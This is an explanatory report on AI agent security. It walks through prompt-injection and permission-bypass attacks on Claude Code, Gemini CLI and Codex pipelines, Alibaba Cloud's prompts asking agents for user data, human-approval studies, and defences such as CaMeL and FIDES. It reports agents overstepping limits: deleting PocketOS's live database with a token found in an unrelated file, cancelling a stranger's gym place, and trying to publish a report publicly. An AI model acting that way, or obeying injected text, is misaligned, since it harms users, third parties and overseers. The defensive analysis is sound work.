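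The harness could attach a source and date to every note. Software outside the model should write these labels, because a model misled by a false e-mail may record the e-mail's claim as a confirmed change. Labels become harder to maintain when the agent combines notes. A cautious rule would give the combined note the label of its least trusted source, but if an agent reads suppliers' mail all day, almost all of its memory would soon be labelled untrusted.

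It's probably simpler to let the invoice agent use memory in its work, but never to decide where to send money. The agent can treat the note as a sign that the supplier may have changed banks, and take the account number from the verified list.

### Three coding pipelines

In July 2026, Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, disclosed a set of attacks that exploited what one part of a pipeline accepted from another. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own GitHub repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) notes that Meged used the default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame their users for setting the agents up badly.

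#### Anthropic

Anthropic's pipeline starts when someone mentions Claude in a GitHub issue, such as a bug report. Nobody approves the agent's commands one by one, so Anthropic decided in advance which commands the agent could run and added 23 checks. In Meged's first attack, the checks accepted part of a permitted command as harmless text, but the program that received the command treated that text as an instruction to run. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's general access to commands.

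Some commands that only read files still ran without approval. A separate rule confined reading to the project's folder but covered only some of these commands, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on Meged's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The agent could therefore read the pipeline's secret keys. Another feature published the agent's tool results, including the keys, in a summary of the run.

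The leak occurred because the harness approved the file read without checking who would see the result. Allowing the read and providing a summary are easy to defend separately, since reading a file changes nothing and a summary helps developers understand what the agent did.

When Meged first reported the file reading, Anthropic replied that it was outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. It said it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but would be interested to hear of a way to steal data. This position makes some sense for a developer using an agent on her own computer, since she can read the files anyway, but much less for a pipeline that takes requests from strangers. After Meged showed that the secrets could get out, Anthropic closed that route.

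The final attack used a list of about 98 websites that the agent could visit without asking permission to look up documentation, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Anthropic had approved the whole site, including pages an attacker controlled, and that this approval overrode the operator's own tool restrictions. Hugging Face counted the agent's requests as downloads, so an attacker could receive information without the agent sending anyone a message.

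Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The advisory's severity score of 6.5 applies only to the Hugging Face route, so comparing it with Google's 10.0 doesn't show which company's pipeline was less secure overall.

#### Google

Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in its repository, where any GitHub user could open an issue. The harness removed secret keys from the information it gave the agent's process. But the process that started the agent still held the keys, and Witts reports that the agent's process could read them there.

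A list of permitted commands should have made this harder to exploit. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, however, Gemini CLI ignored the list's detailed limits when it ran in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, so permitting one harmless command let the agent run any command. Either protection might have made up for a weakness in the other, but neither worked as the operator would have expected.

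Google's new version enforces the detailed list in automatic mode as well. The advisory credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI split its pipeline into two stages, usually a sensible precaution. In the first, its Codex agent read a GitHub issue submitted by a stranger and classified it. Ordinary software checked the classification. The second stage, which held a token for making changes on GitHub, then applied the label.

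But both stages used the same folder, and Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md from that folder as instructions. An attacker who manipulated the first stage could make it write that file, and the second stage, using its own token, would then follow the attacker's instructions. The check between the stages passed because it examined only the classification, which was correct.

OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow into jobs, each with its own copy of the project, and made the working environment read-only. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. The researchers nevertheless warned of continuing risk in other organisations' pipelines with the same arrangement, according to Underhill. Companies that built similar workflows have to make the changes themselves, because OpenAI can repair only its own.

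### Why Meged blames the harness

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the actual vulnerabilities are in the harness. He argues that the harness decides early that something is safe, and later parts of the system rely on that decision in situations it didn't cover.

A perfectly robust model would have ignored the hostile issues in Anthropic's and OpenAI's pipelines, so the model also failed there. The case for blaming the harness is mostly practical. The attendee's notes on Meged's talk cite Anthropic's warning, in its own documentation, that attackers may get past its filter for hidden instructions. A vendor that expects some hostile text to reach the model can't rely on the model always ignoring it. Google's automatic trust in folders is stronger evidence for Meged's view,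 because that flaw was in the harness and didn't depend on the model.

Meged wants systems to check trust again when they use something, as well as when they first approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warn about relying on remembered checks. Repeating the original check wouldn't have been enough here, because the file-reading commands really were read-only and would have passed again. The harness needed to check who would see the output before publishing it.

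He advises operators to trace everything the agent produces or can alter to where another part of the system uses it. For the invoice agent, this might reveal that a summary meant for the finance team also appears on a website for suppliers. The agent would still be allowed to look up bank details, but including them in the summary would disclose them to outsiders.

Meged also criticises paying researchers for each bug, which he thinks encourages a company to consider the matter closed when the same design weakness remains. Anthropic paid him for findings over successive rounds, and he says it treated him well and that its fixes weren't careless. Anthropic could reasonably answer that each patch removed a real attack. But Meged says the attacks became harder to detect each time, which is a reason not to judge progress only by the number of closed bugs.

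These were demonstrations, and neither advisory mentions criminals using the flaws. Three vendors are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. But the companies that build the agents made these mistakes in their own pipelines, so it's hard to blame inexperience.

### Alibaba Cloud's request to visiting agents

In each of the attacks so far, someone without a legitimate role put text in a place the agent trusted. In December 2026, the text came from a supplier the user had chosen. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error responses that included requests for AI agents to provide information about their users' computers.

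A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro found the responses after about an hour of normal use. Instead of results, some queries returned a long block of English text addressed to his agent. The text was a request for the computer's login name, the e-mail address attached to his code, the location of the project's repository, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which was needed to answer his queries. He didn't supply the information, and there is no public evidence that anyone else's agent did.

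The developer checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. He also received the response through a different program when he included the official tool's identifying text. These checks make an impostor unlikely, although they come from one person's computer and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts.

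The company described them as a security measure. It said that an agent's frequent requests had triggered an abuse detection system, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. A high rate of requests wouldn't by itself explain why the developer also got the prompt after a single request.

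The text really came from Alibaba Cloud, but the certificate couldn't establish that Alibaba Cloud was entitled to the information. Similarly, a bank can prove that its letter is genuine and still have no right to ask an employee for her employer's confidential files.

Alibaba Cloud has a right to protect its service by refusing requests, limiting how often they arrive, or requiring a customer to verify an account before continuing. An agent should generally obey an instruction to wait a minute before trying again, because that instruction concerns the supplier's own service. Treating every such response as an attack would be impractical.

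The supplier has no similar authority over the customer's computer or the agent's instructions. It could have required an answer for further access, and the customer could then have decided whether to accept. Instead, it asked the agent, which could read the information but was not authorized to disclose it. This fits the definition of a confused deputy even if the supplier's purpose was honest. A good purpose might be a reason for the customer to agree, but the agent can't agree on the customer's behalf.

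The same rule applies to tool descriptions. For example, the supplier of a fact-of-the-day tool may explain how to request a fact, but not how to send WhatsApp messages.

Some requests are harder to classify. A cloud provider investigating a stolen account might reasonably ask which program made a particular request, and the agent may be the quickest source of the answer. An operator could let the agent give its name and version but require a person's approval before it discloses anything about the user, the project or its instructions. The harness would have to enforce that limit, because a model that decides whether the request sounds reasonable would again be judging text by how convincing it is.

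## Supervision, approval and review after the fact

Requiring a person's approval before an agent discloses something helps only if that person pays attention, and companies deploy agents partly so that people don't have to pay attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe agentic systems as intended to work "without continuous human intervention", which allows for very different amounts of supervision.

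### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person can watch the agent throughout, approve each action before it happens, approve only exceptional actions, or review the records afterwards.

| Arrangement | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout | The rest of a mistake that unfolds slowly, such as a long series of wrong edits to supplier records | A single fast action, such as one payment or deletion |
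| Approving each action | Any action that the approver recognises as harmful from the request | Harm that the request doesn't reveal, or that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Approving only exceptions | Recognisable harm in the categories that somebody singled out in advance | Everything outside those categories |
| Reviewing records afterwards | A repetition of the harm, or a lasting loss if there is still time to undo the action | The first occurrence |

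Watching an agent is less strict than approving each of its actions, because a watched agent doesn't wait for the person watching. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval takes eight hours and twenty minutes a day. Reading all the records afterwards at the same pace takes just as long. Checking a random sample of 50 takes only 25 minutes, but any particular bad payment has a 5% chance of being in the sample.

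Most companies that run busy agents will end up approving exceptional actions beforehand and reviewing some of the rest later. They have to decide which actions can wait for review.

### Actions that nobody can undo

If the invoice agent files a document in the wrong folder, a reviewer can move it back on Friday. But if it emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the reviewer can't undo the disclosure, because the stranger may have copied them. Someone therefore has to decide whether to allow a disclosure before it happens, either at the time or by writing a rule in advance.

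Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the only safeguard had been a reviewer reading the log the next morning, the report would already have been public by then.

Whether someone can undo an action also depends on the system that carries it out. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a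 storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Deleting the volume took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the backups.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion like this, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, says the company has since added the same delay to the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him plenty of time. The delay would be much less useful to a company that reviews its agents' work once a week.

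Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway confirmed it had recovered the data. But the recovery came too late for the rental companies, which had no record of bookings when customers arrived to collect their cars on the Saturday morning after the deletion. A reversible action may still need approval if people depend on the result before anyone can reverse it.

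### Whether an approving person is a boundary

An approval prompt might not have saved the database. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to indicate that it held live data. A developer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

Human approval is a trust boundary only if the request contains enough information to reveal the harm and the approver uses it. An attacker can also supply text that misleads the approver.

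Reviewers' attention fades even when they have good information. People tend to monitor an automated system less carefully when it usually works and they have other things to do, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. Each uneventful check makes the next one seem less necessary, although the chance of a dangerous request may be the same.

Approval prompts for coding agents seem likely to produce this habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Measuring their attention would require knowing which requests they should have refused.

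Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone approving 1,000 actions in one sitting would make 95% of the decisions after the fiftieth prompt.

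Developers working on their own code have more to lose than the testers did and would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the other 116, which it allowed, the testers had refused only 6. Adding a tester's approval to everything the check allowed would have raised the proportion caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for interrupting someone all day.

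The check can fail too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks designed to get past it, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic has also published figures from real use, covering sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

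Many users had also stopped approving actions one by one before Anthropic changed the default. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A company that requires approval of every action may still have agents that nobody is supervising.

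### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic published a broader study of agent autonomy in February 2026. It examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News.

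But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. This suggests that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. A user who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request.

The study can't establish that experience causes the change. People who distrust the agent may quit before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. According to Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time. Some users may always have wanted the agent to act more independently and needed time to find the setting.

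Interrupting an agent works well when it spends half an hour rewriting the wrong part of a program. It could have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if somebody had been watching closely enough to notice the agent searching for a token.

### The gym waiting list

The PocketOS agent acted on its owner's data. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case in which a stranger bore the loss. A man had asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes for him. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

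The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The assistant reported that it had cancelled the first person's place, which moved the man up to third. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking system checked whose account was making a reservation or joining a list, but not whose reservation was being cancelled. When the man asked the assistant to restore the stranger's place, the account checks prevented it.

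The Next Web reports that the assistant cancelled the place before the man asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the request first. The order affects how much blame he deserves, since no ordinary feature of the system would have moved him to the top.

The evidence for the whole story is also fairly thin. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says the story met public scepticism because the man's employer sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, discussed the case the day after ABC's report, but it relied on that report and didn't claim to have investigated.

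If the account is accurate, approval would probably have worked here. The man was alarmed when he learned what had happened, so he would presumably have refused a request that clearly described it. But he also stood to gain, and a less considerate user might have agreed. The stranger had no say, and user approval protects the user much better than it protects other people. If the gym had checked that each cancellation came from the person who held the place, it would have protected the stranger from both the assistant and its user.

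### Whether malice matters

Neither case involved an attacker. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes what the man wrote about his assistant: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." A model immune to prompt injection could have done the same things, because no outsider had written instructions for the agent in either case.

As with injections and backdoors, the cause made no difference to the systems receiving the requests. Railway's API received a deletion command with a valid token, and the booking system received a cancellation it had no rule against. A company that plans only for attackers will miss many of the cases it needs to cover.

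Malice affects how likely harm is and how bad it gets. An attacker looks for the most damaging action and tries again after a refusal, perhaps with a more convincing lie, while an agent that misjudges a task may do so only once. Malice can also decide who is legally responsible. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* reports that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The man in that case had only asked for a place in a class, and no one has reported any charges.

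### What audit records can show

Companies that rely on review after the fact need records that show harm. A typical log contains the account that made each request, the action, the values, the time and the result. From this, a reviewer can establish that the invoice agent paid $600 to a certain account, but not that anyone wanted the payment.

When a trusted agent does something harmful, it uses the same account and the same kinds of request as in its normal work. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API treated the deletion like a command from a person or a routine script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help,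 because the agent appears to be doing its normal work.

Log entries with more context make the problem easier to spot. In the PocketOS case, Crane says he created the token only to add and remove web domains. An entry reading "token used to delete a volume" looks ordinary, whereas "domain-management token used to delete a volume" should make a reviewer stop. The gym's records could also expose the cancellation if they listed both who cancelled and who held the place. OpenAI's advice to link each action to the task and the person who started it has the same purpose.

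The agent must not be able to alter these records. In another scenario from the Australian guidance, someone asks an agent that installs software updates to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its access is broad enough to allow it, and reviewers lose the evidence they would need.

An agent's explanation of its actions is a poor substitute for a log. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession. Live Science cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent is likely to apologize in response to an angry question, whether or not the apology describes what happened. The recorded sequence of commands, from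 the search for a token to the deletion, is much better evidence.

### Keeping approval for the actions that need it

Human approval can still be useful. The testers did badly at finding one dangerous command among many routine ones, but deciding whether to sign a contract is a different task. A clerk may know that the company plans to drop its document-signing subscription next month. Neither the model nor a fixed rule would account for that plan if no document the agent can read mentions it.

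The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice to make. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the rate isn't direct evidence that people would spot danger.

Official advice still favours human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly those that may involve other users or other organisations' services. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a message to a person's phone.

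A reviewer who has fewer actions to approve can spend more time on each. If 20 of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily actions need approval, a clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour and forty minutes. The 20 might include new contracts, first payments to new accounts and messages that would send bank details outside the company. Somebody has to choose these categories in advance, and software outside the model has to hold the actions until the clerk approves or rejects them.

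The request should also describe the effect in terms the clerk can judge. For a payment, she needs the supplier's name, the amount, the reason, and the requested account next to the verified one. For a deletion, she needs to know what the data is, who uses it and whether it can be restored. This information should come from the company's own systems, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too.

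If the clerk has gone home, the safest default is for the agent to wait for approval. Muruaga's gateway completed fewer tasks when nobody could approve the high-impact ones, but for most invoices, waiting means the payment goes out the next morning.

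## Limits enforced outside the model

A spending limit in the payment service works at any hour and, unlike approval by a clerk, doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. But it only blocks spending above the limit, so a company also needs to know what harm its agent could still do with every limit in force.

### Measuring the possible damage

OpenAI suggests three measures. An agent's reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with the company's controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision.

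Suppose the company's account holds $200,000, and the invoice agent can read 300 suppliers' bank details and e-mail anyone. At first, the payment service accepts any payment the balance covers. The company then adds two limits to the service. The agent can spend at most $10,000 on each weekly batch of invoices, which the clerk has to start, and it can pay only those suppliers' verified accounts. An accountant checks the payments every four weeks.

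| Measure | Before the limits | After the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | $200,000, any bank account, all the bank details, any e-mail address | $10,000 per batch, 300 verified accounts, all the bank details, any e-mail address |
| Maximum completed effect | $200,000 paid to a fraudster and all the bank details disclosed | $10,000 paid wrongly to suppliers and all the bank details disclosed |
| Effective blast radius | $200,000 paid to a fraudster and all the bank details disclosed | $40,000 paid wrongly to suppliers and all the bank details disclosed |

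Before the company adds the limits, nothing interrupts the agent, so the maximum completed effect equals the blast radius. Afterwards, the agent must stop at $10,000 until the clerk starts another batch. She may not know of any problem, so four bad batches, totaling $40,000, could go out before the accountant notices. Genuine suppliers would probably return most of the money, unless one of them had sent inflated invoices to get it.

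Neither limit protects the bank details, because neither applies to e-mail. OpenAI similarly points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a drafted reply to a customer doesn't undo the agent's reading of confidential records or stop the data from getting out by other routes.

OpenAI also advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. If the harness applied the spending cap, someone who stole the agent's token could avoid the cap by calling the payment service directly. A second model can review payments and flag odd ones, but OpenAI doesn't consider this enough on its own to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

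### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, so an instruction in a stranger's invoice could make it email out the suppliers' bank details. Removing any one of the three would prevent this theft.

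External communication includes loading an image from a web address, because an agent can put stolen data in the address. Willison also points to GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three properties in one tool. It could read public issues written by an attacker, look up information in private projects and publish that information in a proposed code change.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

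- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting afresh should work under supervision, such as human approval.

Meta's example of such a task is an e-mail assistant that reads mail from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The user could restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient, but each restriction would make the assistant less useful.

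Agents that obey the rule can still do harm, as Meta's other examples illustrate.

| Properties the agent has | Meta's example | Harm that is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive access | A travel assistant that needs confirmation to book | A false summary persuades the user to confirm a bad booking |
| Untrusted input and outward action | A research assistant that browses the web without private data | A hostile page makes it submit spam through other sites' forms |
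| Sensitive access and outward action | A coding agent that reads only trusted text | It deletes a live database by mistake |

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because his own trifecta covers only data theft. He later added an objection to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. He argued that this combination can cause harm even without access to anything sensitive.

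The rule works better as a minimum standard than as a complete safeguard. Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against agents' mistakes. Extending "sensitive" to every system an agent can damage could fix the rule, but almost any agent that acts on strangers' text would then break it.

The company could remove some of the invoice agent's access to sensitive data by redesigning the payment tool. If the agent only named a supplier and the payment service filled in the account number, the agent would not need to read the bank details. It would still read confidential invoices and correspondence, so the company would still need to limit its e-mail.

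### What NVIDIA's testers exploited

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same four problems.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone with access to the internal network. An intern could have asked such an agent to do something only a manager was allowed to do. NVIDIA recommends admitting only named users and matching the agent's permissions to those of the person using it.

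Many agents could also run arbitrary commands. Companies often use a second model to review the commands, but it tends to accept routine ones, such as installing a software package. If an attacker controls the package, installing it can run the attacker's code. An agent that can only write files may be just as dangerous, because another program may later run a file the agent has changed. NVIDIA advises companies to avoid command-line tools where possible. If an agent needs one, the tool should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the agent's access to the rest of the machine and the network.

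Without limits on outbound connections, the testers could attack more easily by opening a direct connection from the agent's machine to their own. With strict limits, they had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA's remedy is to block all connections except those the task needs, using controls that the agent can't change.

The testers also found passwords and tokens in files, command histories and settings that agents could read. Network limits didn't fully protect these secrets, because the testers gradually led agents to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA recommends storing credentials in a secrets manager outside the agent's environment and giving each task a short-lived token with narrow permissions.

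A sponsored article in SC Media, by an author at the security company Sophos, explains how two of these protections can fail. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools it needs for its job. A separate program can add a password to the agent's requests so that the model never sees it, but an agent that chooses the address can still send the password to an attacker's server. The article recommends "sealed" tools, where the agent chooses an operation and its values, and a separate program holds the password and builds the request.

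### CaMeL: planning before reading

Network limits can't stop an agent that is allowed to send e-mail from sending it to the wrong person. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) deals with this by planning the task before any model reads untrusted content. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

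In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest e-mail, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.
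2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, starts running the program. It fetches the e-mail and labels the text with its source and with who may read it. The privileged model doesn't see the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns an answer in the form of an e-mail address. The address inherits the e-mail's label.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the policy for sending e-mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

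If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it fails because the program has no such step and the only model that read it has no tools. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which was a flaw in Willison's original design. CaMeL catches this at the policy check because the address came from an untrusted e-mail.

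The check doesn't establish whether the address belongs to Bob. If Bob has changed his address and written to say so, the user gets the same question as in an attack.

CaMeL also checks only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only at the disconnection, after running every earlier step. The paper's extension to CaMeL turns the plan into a map of possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The map treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so the extension can reject safe plans.

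### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that the tests of PAuth and Progent also drew on. It originally had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and Slack. Hostile text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, such as the body of an e-mail. After each run, conventional software checks whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did, for example whether money moved.

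CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises the results as much better security than three other defences, including Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. AgentDojo's creators called its attacks relatively simple, but that matters less for CaMeL than for a model trained to resist attacks, because CaMeL's checks depend on where a value came from, and rewording an attack doesn't change that.

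CaMeL can be expensive to run. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested both on small language models. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent and 17,100 for CapLite. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, or 0.14%, and CapLite let through none. Both systems completed about 29% of tasks under attack, but small models complete fewer tasks anyway, so that figure doesn't measure how much CaMeL would reduce task completion with a better model.

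The overhead also depends on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models' output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

### FIDES: tracking who could have written or read the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data but lets the agent plan as it goes. An integrity label records whether outsiders could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, it also combines the labels. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, then only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

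FIDES applies two main policies. An agent can take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice, and it can send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy would stop an attack that Microsoft describes, in which a stranger posts in a public code project and asks an agent to publish information from a private one.

If untrusted text entered the planning model's context, the agent would lose permission for most of its useful actions. FIDES therefore stores such text in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the e-mails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the agent passes to the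 calendar. An attacker can still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but can't get an instruction into the planning model's context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the yes-or-no restriction. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack. The middle column gives results for an ordinary agent with labels and policies but no variables.

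| Setting | No policies | Policies without variables | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed a simple average of 84% of tasks, compared with 42% under policies without variables and 50% under FIDES. Hiding text in variables therefore recovered some of the usefulness that the policies removed. Costa and colleagues call the remaining loss "modest", which understates it for GPT-4o. With o1, a better reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over policies without variables grew from 8 percentage points to 16, and newer models may do better still.

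The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's software had counted three against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. Some of the cases they rejected across their tests were actions that the policies allowed, such as certain Slack messages, so the count of zero means that no attack broke the policies.

Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo ever placed an attack in it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. They didn't run CaMeL in the same tests, so their results don't show which system is better.

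### What companies can use in late 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Developers can now use FIDES without building their own version, but its release doesn't show how many have turned it on. Microsoft also wrote that most production agents still relied on a warning in the prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions.

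CaMeL seems to be further from production. According to the SC Media article, no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted it or Willison's earlier design. Sophos has an interest in recommending other protections, and the article, which cites a study from April 2026, may have missed later releases.

Sandboxes are much more widely available, but users often have to turn them on. The article gives Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples. A company that assumes its agent runs in a sandbox should check its settings.

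### Objections and replies

#### Lost usefulness

One objection to these limits is that people want agents to respond to what they read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works and found that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks. FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks by design because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

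Real work may include more such tasks than AgentDojo does. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that ignores all outside instructions would do badly on it.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper by 11 researchers who accept this loss and prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security. This suits the invoice agent, because the company doesn't need it to follow arbitrary instructions in an invoice. The agent can take the amount from the purchase order and send any invoice that doesn't match to the clerk. The objection is stronger for a personal assistant, whose tasks are much less predictable.

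#### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, concedes this and warns that users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison adds that he has trouble thinking through security policies even after two decades in the field.

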